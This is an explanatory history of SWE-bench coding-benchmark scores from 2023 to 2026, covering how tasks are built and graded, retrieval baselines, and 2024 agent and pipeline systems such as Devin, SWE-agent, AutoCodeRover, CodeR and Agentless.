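# The rise of SWE-bench scores, 2023 to 2026

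## How a patch is scored

SWE-bench is a fixed set of problems, with a marking scheme, for testing AI systems that write software. Each problem is a real bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project, and the AI system has to change the project's code to fix the bug or add the feature. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, published the benchmark in October 2023 in the paper *SWE-bench*. By the following summer, OpenAI was using it as one of several tests of whether its models could act on their own, an ability it tracked as a possible source of catastrophic risk. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as OpenAI's reason for looking closely at how the scoring works.

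The scoring relies on a few practices of open-source programmers. A repository is a project's folder of code together with the record of past changes to it. Many projects keep theirs on GitHub, a website where strangers can read the code, report problems and propose changes. An issue is a numbered ticket that describes a bug or asks for a feature. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can discuss, send back or merge (accept into the code). The changes are stored as a patch, a text file that names the files to edit and marks each line to add with a plus sign and each line to remove with a minus sign. Careful projects also ask contributors for unit tests, which are short pieces of code that each run one part of the program on a known input and report a failure if the output is wrong.

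### From pull request to task

A merged pull request that closes an issue and includes tests provides a problem, a working solution and a way to check other solutions. Because this material already existed, Jimenez and colleagues could build a large benchmark with little manual work.

SWE-bench began with about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, including the web framework Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the algebra system SymPy. A script kept those that maintainers had merged, that referred to an issue using a phrase such as "fixes #24", and that edited at least one file with a word like "test" in its path. That left 11,407 candidates.

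For each candidate, the team then installed the project as it stood just before the pull request, added the new tests, and ran them before and after applying the human fix. They dropped candidates that would not install and those in which no test went from failing to passing, since the results would not show whether a patch had fixed the problem. They also tried to drop candidates whose tests called functions or classes introduced by the fix itself, because a solver would have to guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in forty. Django supplies 850 of them and SymPy 386, together more than half of the benchmark.

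The script also splits each pull request into a test patch, which contains the edits to test files, and a reference patch, which contains everything else. The reference patch is the human-written fix, and many papers call it the gold patch. The AI system gets the text of the issue, including any comments posted before work on the fix began, and the whole repository as it was when the pull request started. It is not given either patch and has to return its own.

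Issues average 195 words, and repositories average 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, not counting tests. The median reference patch changes only around 15 lines, usually inside a single function, so a good part of the difficulty is finding the lines to change.

### What counts as resolved

A program scores each patch automatically. It resets the repository to its starting state, installs it, adds the test patch, then applies the AI system's patch and runs the tests. If the AI system's patch is badly formatted, the program tries to fix it by recalculating line numbers and removing unneeded lines. If the patch still can't be applied, the task scores zero. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, these steps now run in a container, a sealed software environment that keeps results consistent across computers.

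A patch resolves its task only if it passes every test on two lists, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the patch addresses the issue. PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has not broken anything that already worked. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

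The score on the whole benchmark is the resolved rate:

$$\text{resolved rate} = \frac{\text{number of tasks on which all required tests pass}}{\text{number of tasks in the set}}$$

"Required tests" here means the FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS tests together. Both lists come only from the test files that the original pull request edited, so a patch can still count as a success if it breaks existing behaviour that is tested only in other files.

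### One issue, from report to verdict

SymPy is a library that does algebra with symbols rather than numbers. It often rearranges a formula when a user enters it. Its `kernS` function is for users who want to keep the formula closer to the way they typed it.

One user gave `kernS` the formula `(2*x)/(x-1)` and it crashed. The issue, which OpenAI reprints as an example of a good task, has only a title ("kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment"), three lines of code that trigger the crash, and a note of the line where Python stopped. The error message means that, for this formula, `kernS` reads the variable `kern` before it has a value.

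An AI system receives that text and the SymPy repository from just before the repair. It has to find the function, work out why some formulas reach the bad line with `kern` unset, and write a patch. Different repairs could work, such as giving `kern` a value earlier or skipping the line when `kern` is unset.

After the system has handed in its patch, the marking program runs the FAIL_TO_PASS test, to which the original pull request had added this line:

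`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The test requires `kernS` to accept the formula from the issue and return the matching SymPy expression. This line crashes on the old code and passes with any correct repair. One of the software developers who reviewed tasks for OpenAI judged that the test would accept every correct solution, which is not true of every test in the benchmark.

A patch can still fail here in two ways. It might stop the crash by making `kernS` return nothing, which makes the comparison in the new test false. Or it might handle this formula correctly but break another that an older test covers. In that case the new test passes but a PASS_TO_PASS test fails, so the task stays unresolved.

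A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how strict this is. The library's `HuberRegressor`, a tool that fits a line to data, crashed when the data consisted of true/false values instead of numbers. The task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test, which supplies true/false data, and nine PASS_TO_PASS tests of things that `HuberRegressor` already did correctly. A patch that only adds a blank line passes nine of the ten tests, and so does a patch that fixes the crash but breaks one older feature. Both score zero. With partial credit, the blank-line patch would score 90% without fixing anything, which is a fairly good reason not to give partial credit.

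Claude 2, a 2023 model from the AI company Anthropic, passed all ten tests on this task when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the file that needed editing. They still had reservations about the patch, because Claude 2 had written a new conversion function where the human programmer had used an option that scikit-learn already offered. If a patch passes the tests, the task counts as resolved, even if a maintainer would have asked for cleaner code.

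It would matter if the all-or-nothing rule hid a large amount of nearly correct work. In 2023 it did not. Jimenez and colleagues took 1,078 patches that Claude 2 had written with the right files in front of it, all of which applied successfully, and sorted them by the tests they passed:

| Outcome | Patches |
|---|---|
| All required tests pass | 110 |
| Issue fixed, but something else broken | 26 |
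| Issue partly fixed, nothing broken | 15 |
| Issue partly fixed, something else broken | 20 |
| No FAIL_TO_PASS test passes, nothing broken | 471 |
| No FAIL_TO_PASS test passes, something else broken | 436 |

Giving full credit to all 61 near misses would have raised Claude 2's resolved rate in that experiment from 4.8% to about 7.5%. Most of the failures were not close to a fix, and more than 400 patches made the program worse.

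### Task sets, models and scaffolds

A resolved rate means little without the name of the task set behind it. The maintainers of SWE-bench publish leaderboards for several sets, and other groups have built their own in the same format. Four matter for the history of the scores:

- Original SWE-bench: the full 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories, published in October 2023.
- SWE-bench Lite: an easier and cheaper subset of 300 original tasks, none of which needs edits to more than one file.
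- SWE-bench Verified: a subset of 500 original tasks that human reviewers judged fair, published in August 2024.
- SWE-bench Pro: a separate, harder set from the company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, published in September 2025.

A score also depends on both the language model and the software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness" in some sources). A language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so the scaffold does these things. The scaffold gives the model the issue, runs the model's commands, returns their output and collects the final patch.

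Scaffolds vary widely in size. The SWE-bench team maintains a very small one, mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a bash shell, a text interface for typing commands. The model might list the files, open one, change a line and run the program to see what happens, issuing one command at a time until it submits a patch. Some larger systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard make several attempts at a task or add a review stage before they submit.

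The choice of scaffold can change the same model's score about tenfold. In August 2024 OpenAI pointed out that its GPT-4 model had resolved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite in an early scaffold that fetched relevant files for it, and 28.3% in a scaffold called CodeR. A leaderboard entry is therefore a score for one model in one scaffold, and two entries compare models cleanly only when the scaffold is the same. Some testers keep the scaffold fixed for that reason. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, uses mini-SWE-agent for nearly all of the 88 entries on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard.

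Between 2023 and 2026 the best published scores rose from about 2% to about 96%, partly because the benchmark changed. In October 2023 the top result in the paper by Jimenez and colleagues was Claude 2's 1.96% on the original SWE-bench, or 45 of 2,294 tasks. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from which reviewers had removed those they considered unfair. That score is an average over five runs and equals between 477 and 478 tasks. In July Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5.

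## October 2023: models with retrieved files and no tools

Claude 2 scored 1.96% without opening a file or running a command. Jimenez and colleagues tested it, and every other model in their paper, with a retrieval baseline, which is about the simplest scaffold possible. A search program picked files from the repository, a script pasted them into a prompt with the issue, and the model wrote a patch in one reply. Nobody ran the patch before grading, and the model got no second try.

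The search step was necessary because the repositories were too big for the models' context windows. A context window is the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model can handle at once. The models in the paper had windows of about 16,000 tokens to 100,000 or a little more, while the average repository in the benchmark has millions of tokens.

### Ranking files by shared words

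The search program used BM25, a formula that search engines have relied on since the 1990s. It treats the issue as a bag of search words and scores each file by the words the two have in common, ignoring word order and meaning. For an issue $Q$ and a file $D$, the score is

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{q \in Q}\text{IDF}(q)\cdot\frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(q,D)$ is the number of times the word $q$ occurs in the file, $|D|$ is the file's length, and $L$ is the average length of all files. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ are usually set near 1.5 and 0.75. The first factor measures how rare the word is:

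$$\text{IDF}(q)=\ln\left(\frac{N-n(q)+0.5}{n(q)+0.5}+1\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of files and $n(q)$ the number that contain the word.

The SymPy issue is about `kernS`. If that name occurs in two of SymPy's roughly 1,700 files, its rarity factor is about 6.5, while a word found in half the files gets 0.7. A match on `kernS` therefore counts roughly nine times as much as a match on the common word. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, so in a file of average length, ten occurrences score only about twice as much as one. The term with $|D|$ lowers the scores of long files, which contain more words of every kind by chance.

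This works well when the user names the function that crashed, but badly when the user describes a symptom in words that don't appear in the faulty code. To help a little, Jimenez and colleagues put each file's path at the top of its text, so that a file name in the issue would count as a match.

The script then took files from the top of the ranking until it reached a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens. Each model ran at every limit that fitted its context window, and the paper reports each model's best result. The rest of the prompt consisted of short instructions, the issue, an example patch file, and a request to answer with a single patch.

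### The first results

Jimenez and colleagues also ran an easier version of the test, in which they gave the model exactly the files that the reference patch edits. They call this "oracle" retrieval. Programmers don't start with that information, but providing it separates the skill of repairing the code from that of finding it.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Resolved with BM25 files | Resolved with handed-over files |
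|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 100,000 | 1.96% | 4.80% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | at least 100,000 | 0.70% | 3.97% |
| SWE-Llama 7b | at least 100,000 | 0.70% | 3.01% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 16,385 | 0.20% | 0.52% |
| GPT-4 (574 tasks only) | 32,768 | 0.00% | 1.74% |

GPT-4 was expensive, so it ran on a random quarter of the benchmark, 574 tasks. It resolved none of them with files retrieved by BM25 and ten when given the right files. The sample does not seem to have been unusually hard, since Claude 2 resolved 23 of the same tasks when given the right files.

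Limited context windows lowered both OpenAI models' scores. The provided files fit into GPT-4's window for 84% of tasks and into ChatGPT-3.5's for only 58%, and the remaining tasks counted as failures. But this explains little of the low scores, because counting only the tasks for which each model produced a patch raises GPT-4's score to only about 2.1% and ChatGPT-3.5's to 0.9%.

### SWE-Llama, a model trained for the task

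The two SWE-Llama models were created for the paper. Among models with publicly available weights, only the CodeLlama family could handle such long prompts in 2023, but it could not do the task. When asked for a patch, it typically produced placeholder text or unrelated code.

Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it, continuing its training on examples of the task. They collected 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 Python repositories outside the benchmark's 12. About 10,000 remained after they dropped examples longer than 30,000 tokens. Each example contained an issue, the files that the human fix had edited, and the human patch as the answer to imitate. Training the larger, 13-billion-parameter version took 47 hours on eight graphics processors. SWE-bench still offers the weights and training data for download.

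When the prompt contained the right files, SWE-Llama 13b, a fairly small model, resolved 91 tasks and Claude 2 resolved 110. Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama 13b did, so together the two models resolved about 163, or 7% of the benchmark.

SWE-Llama 13b fell to 0.70% with files retrieved by BM25, a much steeper drop than Claude 2's. This is likely because its training prompts contained only files that needed edits, so it learned to edit every file it saw, but most files that BM25 retrieves need no change.

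### What the search missed

BM25 often failed to find the files that needed editing:

| Token limit | Tasks with every needed file in the prompt | Tasks with none of them | Claude 2 resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 26% | 65% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 | 40% | 49% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 | 46% | 42% | 1.22% |

At the prompt length limit where Claude 2 did best, about two-thirds of tasks had prompts that contained none of the files the human fix edited. A model that cannot open other files has almost no chance of solving those tasks.

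The last column shows that the score fell as the limit rose, even though a larger limit brought in more of the right files. Multiplying Claude 2's 4.80% by the share of tasks in which the search found all the right files gives a rough estimate of the score to expect, which is 1.3% at the smallest limit and 2.2% at the largest. Claude 2 beat the estimate at the smallest limit, perhaps because issues that plainly name their file are also easier to fix. At the largest, 50,000 tokens, it scored only a little over half the estimate, so the extra files seem to have hurt more than they helped.

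Better search would have helped, and an agent that can explore a repository has an obvious advantage over retrieval based on word counts. But even perfect search would have left scores low in 2023, because models failed more than 95% of tasks when given the right files.

### Why the right files were not enough

The length of the input still caused some of the failures. A single source file can have thousands of lines, of which the fix changes only a few. Jimenez and colleagues tested this by cutting the files they gave the models down to the lines that the human fix had changed, plus 15 lines on either side. Claude 2 rose from 4.8% to 5.9%, ChatGPT-3.5 from 0.5% to 1.0%, and GPT-4 reached 3.4%. The cut files showed the models almost exactly where to make the change, but the models still failed on at least 94% of tasks.

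The edited files also left out relevant code, since a function's behaviour can depend on parts of the repository that the fix doesn't change. The model had no way to look up that code. Some issues relied on images, which these models could not see. 32% of the matplotlib tasks have an image in the issue, compared with 2% of tasks overall.

Many answers failed before any test ran. A patch file has to give the line numbers of each change and copy the surrounding lines exactly, and the models often got these wrong. Of the 2,200 patches that Claude 2 wrote with the right files, the marking program could not apply 745, and it applied another 369 only after repairing them. About two thirds of GPT-4's patches would not apply even after repair. When Claude 2 was asked for the whole rewritten file instead of a patch, its score fell to 2.2%. On the shorter half of the tasks, it scored 3.9% with whole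 files and 7.8% with patches.

Small models had the same problem more than two years later. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with every needed file included in a prompt of about 64,000 tokens. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, resolved 7%. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano resolved none, though it resolved 31% of a 100-task sample when working through a shell in mini-SWE-agent. Many of the patches written in a single reply had wrong line numbers or were for files that did not exist. A model working in a shell avoids most of these errors because it edits the files directly and the scaffold generates the patch from its changes.

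The 2023 patches that applied were short. Claude 2's added 4.2 lines and removed 1.9 on average, while the human fixes for the same tasks added 12.0 and removed 5.8. Across all the patches Claude 2 wrote, including those that failed to apply, they were shorter than the human fixes by about the same ratio, so the difference was not just a result of longer patches failing to apply because of bad formatting.

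Jimenez and colleagues read a sample of patches closely and found that the models' fixes were narrow throughout. The models addressed the specific case in the report, rarely used helper functions that the project already had, and struggled when a fix needed changes in several places. Claude 2's patches almost never changed a second file. In one matplotlib task, a user complained that a plotting function accepted `True` for an option but rejected `1`. Claude 2 passed the tests by adding a check for the numbers 1 and 0. The human programmer's patch, which also passed, made the function treat any value other than text as true or false and removed a warning that no longer made sense.

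The models also could not test their answers before submitting them. In one task, Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama found the right function among 1,558 lines of input and rewrote it to behave as if the setting were always on. A test that builds documentation with the setting off caught the mistake, but only after the model had submitted its answer.

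A programmer would run the tests, see the failure and add the missing check. Running the tests would also have flagged many of the Claude 2 patches that broke working code, because most projects already have tests for their existing behaviour. Jimenez and colleagues suggested letting models run their fixes against existing tests before submitting, though the models would still have to write the fixes themselves.

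### Newer models in the same setup

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran two newer, stronger models with larger context windows through the same BM25 baseline on all 2,294 tasks. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in early 2024, resolved 3.79%. GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with four times the context window, resolved 1.31%.

Claude 3 Opus resolved 87 tasks, nearly double Claude 2's 45. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 30, an improvement on GPT-4, which had resolved none of the 574 tasks it was tested on. On SWE-bench Lite, Claude 3 Opus scored 4.33% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67%. With tools in the SWE-agent scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the full benchmark.

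Models without tools later did much better. In *Putting It All into Context* (2025), Jiang, Ruan and colleagues put most of the repository into the prompt, using Google's Gemini models, whose context windows hold one or two million tokens. They removed comments and test files, and where the code was still too long, they had the model rank the files and dropped the least relevant. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 38.0% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.8%.

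These scores are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because the task set was different and the system wrote eight patches per task and used tests to help choose one. But this selection was not the main reason for the scores. On a sample of 100 tasks without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro still resolved 51% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 32%.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 32% to 9% when Jiang and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before writing the fix. The 2023 prompt had called for the patch straight away. Jiang and colleagues also had the model quote the code it wanted to replace and then write the replacement, so it couldn't get line numbers wrong. I suspect Claude 2 also failed some tasks because of its prompt, but none of these papers tested it with the newer one.

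Filling the context window with a single long prompt, without tools, cost about $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct, a scaffold that lets the model explore the repository. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CodeAct scored 46.4%, slightly below the long prompt. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is better at coding but has a smaller context window, CodeAct scored 58.0%.

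## 2024: agents and repair pipelines reach a fifth of all issues

The best score on the original SWE-bench rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to about 20% in August 2024. Most of the systems behind this rise let the model work through a repository in several steps, using one of two designs. In an agent loop, the model issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command until it submits a patch. In a fixed pipeline, programmers set the order of the steps in advance and the model only supplies the answer at each step. The models also improved over the same period, so the new designs don't explain the whole rise.

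### Devin's score on a quarter of the tasks

The first large jump came in March 2024, when Cognition presented Devin, an agent that can use a shell, a code editor and a web browser. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* reported a score of 13.86%, about seven times Claude 2's score with retrieved files.

According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin received the text of each issue and a copy of the repository, and had 45 minutes to work without human help. Cognition had deleted all later changes from the copy so that Devin could not look up the fix there. To save time, the company ran a random sample of 570 of the 2,294 tasks, and Devin resolved 79.

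A random sample of this size gives a fairly good estimate of the full score. If $p$ is the share of tasks resolved, $n$ the size of the sample and $N$ the size of the whole set, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.139\times 0.861}{570}\cdot\frac{1724}{2293}}\approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points. On all 2,294 tasks Devin would therefore probably have scored between 11% and 16%. Even the bottom of that range is more than double the 4.80% that Claude 2 reached when it was given the right files.

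The sample is too small to rank Devin against the agents that appeared soon afterwards. SWE-agent resolved 77 of the same 570 tasks, and AutoCodeRover resolved 72. The sample also seems to have been slightly easier than the full benchmark, since SWE-agent scored 13.5% on the sample and 12.5% on the full set. If Devin's score had dropped by a similar amount, it would have been a little under 13% on the full benchmark.

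The result also does not show how much the agent design contributed, because Cognition did not name the models inside Devin and compared it with models from 2023. A newer model alone probably would not have produced this result, since Claude 3 Opus, released at about the same time, resolved only 3.79% of issues when given retrieved files.

Some of Devin's runs show how running tests and revising code can help. In one scikit-learn task, Devin inserted a line of code exactly as the issue suggested, but the line used a variable that had not yet been defined. Devin ran the tests, saw the errors and corrected the file, which a model limited to one reply could not have done.

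Cognition also gave Devin the hidden tests along with the issue on 100 tasks, so that it could check its work against them, and Devin resolved 23%. Some of the extra successes may have come from details that only the tests reveal, such as the exact wording of an error message.

### SWE-agent and its commands

Cognition kept Devin's code private. SWE-agent, which joined the SWE-bench leaderboard on 2 April 2024, scored about as well, and its code is public, so it is a much better example for studying how an agent loop works.

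At each step the model writes a short thought about what to do next, followed by one command. It can use ordinary shell commands, but Yang and colleagues argued that the shell suits people better than language models. A shell search can return hundreds of irrelevant lines, which take up space in the context window. A shell edit often returns nothing at all, so the model can't see what it changed. SWE-agent therefore adds some simpler commands:

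- `find_file`, `search_file` and `search_dir` look for file names or text. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the scaffold shows none of them and suggests a more specific search.
- `open` shows up to 100 numbered lines of a file and the number of lines above and below them. `scroll_up`, `scroll_down` and `goto` move to other parts of the file.
- `edit` replaces a range of lines with new text and then shows the result.

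For example, in one run the model opened a 3,093-line SymPy file at the code that sorts equations into types. It wrote that the code should check whether all the powers in an equation were the same, then replaced lines 404 to 407 with a version that did. The viewer then showed the new lines.

The `edit` command includes a linter, a program that finds errors in code without running it. If an edit would introduce a serious error, such as a missing bracket, the scaffold discards the edit, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. The scaffold also shortens all but the last five outputs to a single line each, which leaves room for more steps. Once a run has cost $4, the scaffold stops it and submits whatever edits the model has made.

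With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 286 of the 2,294 original tasks, or 12.47%, and 54 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, or 18.0%. The same model had resolved 2.67% of Lite when given files retrieved by BM25. An agent with the shell but none of the special commands resolved 11.0% of Lite, so the loop alone added 8.3 points and the special commands added another 7.

The paper's introduction gives the second gain as 10.7 points. That figure compares SWE-agent, whose prompt includes a worked example, with a shell agent whose prompt had none. The 11.0% is a fairer baseline because it comes from a shell agent whose prompt also included one.

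Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time and ran it on Lite with GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version of SWE-agent | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |
| `edit` without the linter | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
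| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

One percentage point on Lite is three tasks, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the largest probably isn't. Without the `edit` command, the agent solved 23 fewer tasks and did no better than the agent with a plain shell, even though it still had the search commands and the viewer.

Showing search results one at a time, as many text editors do, was worse than having no search commands. The model tended to go through every match, which used up its budget or context window. Showing whole files also lowered the score. In 2023, Claude 2 had also done worse when its prompt contained more files.

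The model began by searching for the relevant code or writing a script to reproduce the bug, and from about the fifth step it mostly alternated between editing and running code. The tasks it resolved took a median of 12 steps and $1.21, while failed ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52. Yang and colleagues therefore doubted that a larger budget would help much.

Editing remained difficult even with the new command. About half of the runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit. The model eventually succeeded with 90.5% of the edits it attempted, but after one failure its chance of recovering was 57.2%. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the failed runs on Lite by cause. In 52% the fix was wrong or too narrow, and 23% got stuck in a series of failed edits.

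### AutoCodeRover and CodeR

Two other systems from the spring of 2024 give the model some of an agent's freedom but keep the steps in a fixed order. *AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) lets the model choose what to read but not what to do afterwards.

AutoCodeRover works in two stages. In the first, the model picks out names from the issue and looks them up with search functions such as `search_class` and `search_method_in_class`. These functions use the program's syntax tree, a representation of the code as nested classes, functions and statements, so they can return one complete function instead of a block of nearby lines. For a class, they return only an outline. After each round of searches, the scaffold prompts the model to decide whether it has seen enough code. In the second stage, the model uses the code it found to write a patch, with up to three tries if the patch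 has the wrong format or does not apply.

One Django issue was a request for an error message to include the value the user had entered. The issue named the class `ModelChoiceField`, and the model guessed that the relevant function was called `clean`. The class had no such function, but its outline listed two others, `to_python` and `validate`, which the issue had not mentioned. The model read both and correctly changed `to_python`. BM25 ranks the files only once, using the words in the issue, so it cannot use what it finds to search further.

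AutoCodeRover resolved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.43 per task, compared with 18.0% at $2.51 for SWE-agent. On the full benchmark, it resolved 285 tasks, one fewer than SWE-agent. It used a slightly later version of GPT-4 Turbo than SWE-agent did, and it never executed the project's code in these runs.

The two systems succeeded on rather different tasks. Together they resolved 80 Lite tasks (27%), including 26 that only AutoCodeRover resolved and 23 that only SWE-agent did. Some of this difference is luck, since AutoCodeRover's result rises to 26% if a task counts as resolved when any of three runs succeeds.

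*CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave the model less control over the order of work and more tools. GPT-4 Turbo plays five roles, each with different instructions and commands. A manager reads the issue and chooses a plan that programmers wrote in advance. In the standard plan, a reproducer writes a test that triggers the bug, a fault localizer ranks the code most likely to be responsible, an editor changes the code, and a verifier runs the tests. Each role works in an agent loop and has to follow the plan. If the issue is unsolved at the end, the manager can make a new plan or give up.

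The fault localizer relies on a technique that is older than language models. It runs the tests and records which parts of the code each test uses. Code that failing tests use and passing tests mostly avoid is suspicious. CodeR measures this with the Ochiai formula:

$$\text{suspiciousness}(s)=\frac{f(s)}{\sqrt{F\,\big(f(s)+p(s)\big)}}$$

Here $f(s)$ and $p(s)$ are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the piece of code $s$, and $F$ is the total number of failing tests. If only one test fails, a function scores 0.5 when that test and three passing tests run it, and 0.1 when that test and 99 passing tests run it.

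CodeR combines the Ochiai score, weighted 0.99, with a BM25 score, weighted 0.01. BM25 therefore mostly breaks ties, which are common because many functions are run by exactly the same tests. Chen and colleagues checked the ranking on 104 issues. The precision of the top-ranked function was 6.6% with the test records alone, 12.3% with BM25 alone and 16.5% with both.

The technique needs a failing test, which a new issue usually lacks. AutoCodeRover had tried it with the benchmark's own hidden tests, and its score on Lite rose from 19% to 22%. The higher score does not count as a normal result, because systems are not supposed to see those tests. CodeR uses a test that its reproducer writes, so its score is a normal result.

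CodeR resolved 85 tasks on Lite, or 28.33%, at $3.09 per task. *MASAI* (2024) reported the same score that month for a system it calls modular, which also divides the work among several agents.

Chen and colleagues argued that choosing a plan at the start works better than deciding each step along the way. In a test on 50 tasks, their system, CodeR, resolved 11, but only 5 without the separate roles and plans and 7 without the fault localizer. The result supports their argument, but 50 tasks are too few to estimate the size of the effect with much precision.

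### Agentless

In July 2024, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the model needed to choose any steps at all. Their system is a fixed pipeline that uses GPT-4o:

1. The model reads the issue and a list of the repository's folders and files, and names the three files most likely to need changes.
2. It reads an outline of those files, which has the headers of classes and functions but not the code inside them, and picks the relevant ones.
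3. It reads the full code of the parts it picked and chooses where to edit. The scaffold asks for this four times and merges the answers in pairs, which gives two sets of locations.
4. For each set, the model reads the chosen code with ten lines on either side and writes 21 patches, 42 in total. Each patch quotes the old code and gives its replacement.
5. The scaffold discards patches that contain syntax errors or break the project's existing tests.
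6. It groups the remaining patches, ignoring differences in spacing and comments, and submits the most common one.

Agentless resolved 82 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, or 27.33%, at $0.34 per task. This was the highest score among open-source systems at the time. In August, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI tested it using Agentless.

The first three steps reduce the code the model has to read. Xia and colleagues tested the second step in a revised version of the system later that year. The model's choices included the code that needed editing for 58% of tasks when it chose from outlines, compared with 54% when it read the complete files. Using outlines also cut the cost per task from $0.15 to $0.02.

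The revised version resolves 96 Lite tasks, or 32.0%, at $0.70 per task. Most of the improvement comes from asking the model to write tests that reproduce the issue and using them to help choose a patch. The system resolved 77 tasks with voting alone. Checking patches against existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the model-written tests raised it to 96.

These tests helped even though most of them were wrong. For 213 tasks, the model produced a test that detected the bug, but only 94 of those tests accepted the human fix. Bad tests did limited damage because the scaffold ignored any test that every patch failed.

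Choosing the right patch was still a weak point. The revised version wrote 40 patches for each task, and at least one was correct for 126 tasks (42%), but the system submitted a correct patch for only 96.

### Did the gains come from agents?

Xia and colleagues argued that the models of 2024 were not yet good enough to choose their own next steps. An agent can take 30 or 40 steps on one issue, and an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. For example, if the model writes a faulty test for the bug, it may spend the rest of the run fixing the wrong thing.

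A comparison using the same model supports them. With GPT-4o, SWE-agent resolved 18.3% of Lite at $2.53 per task. The first version of Agentless resolved nine percentage points more at less than a seventh of the cost. The comparison is not quite fair, because Agentless wrote 42 patches and selected one, while SWE-agent wrote only one. But the extra patches do not seem to explain most of the gap, since the revised Agentless resolved 80 tasks with only four patches per task, against 55 for SWE-agent.

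Aider, an open-source tool for editing code by chat, had also done well without an agent loop. It gives the model a map of the repository's classes and functions, asks which files to edit, and checks the edits with a linter and the existing tests. Aider (2024) reported 26.3% on Lite in May, using up to six attempts per task and stopping at the first patch that passed these checks. The first attempt alone, with GPT-4o, resolved 20.3%, as much as the best agent on the leaderboard at the time.

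In June 2024 Aider reported results on the same 570 tasks that Cognition had used to test Devin. Aider resolved 108 of them with at most two attempts per task, while Devin had resolved 79. With a single attempt per task using GPT-4o, Aider scored 17.0%, about three points above Devin. GPT-4o did not exist when Cognition ran its test, so part of this lead may come from the newer model.

The strongest evidence for agents is the shell experiment by Yang and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo's score on Lite rose from 2.67% to 11.0% when the model could run commands, with no special tools and no extra patches to choose from.

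Better search explains only part of the agents' advantage over retrieval. According to Xia and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo edited the right files in 47% of Lite tasks with BM25 and in 61% with SWE-agent. But SWE-agent resolved nearly seven times as many tasks, so most of the difference must have come after the model had the right file. An agent can read related code, edit files directly instead of writing a patch, and test its changes.

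Xia and colleagues found that the leading commercial agents also beat Agentless on issues that gave no hint of where the problem was, which they attributed to the agents' search tools. These systems had the highest overall scores on Lite as well. One of them, Aide, reached 40.3% in June. *Our SOTA multi-agent coding framework* (Pani, 2024) describes its design, in which each agent handles one part of the code. Aide used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a new Anthropic model. Most commercial developers released only their final patches, so outsiders could not tell which parts of their designs mattered.

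These results suggest that letting the model choose its own steps was not the main cause of the gains. AutoCodeRover matched SWE-agent without running any code, and the revised Agentless resolved 25.7% of Lite by voting alone, also without running code. In all three systems, the model finds the relevant code in several stages and sees only small pieces of it at a time, neither of which the 2023 baseline offered. The designs were also less distinct than the argument implied. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) lists Agentless among software agents while noting that it has no autonomy.

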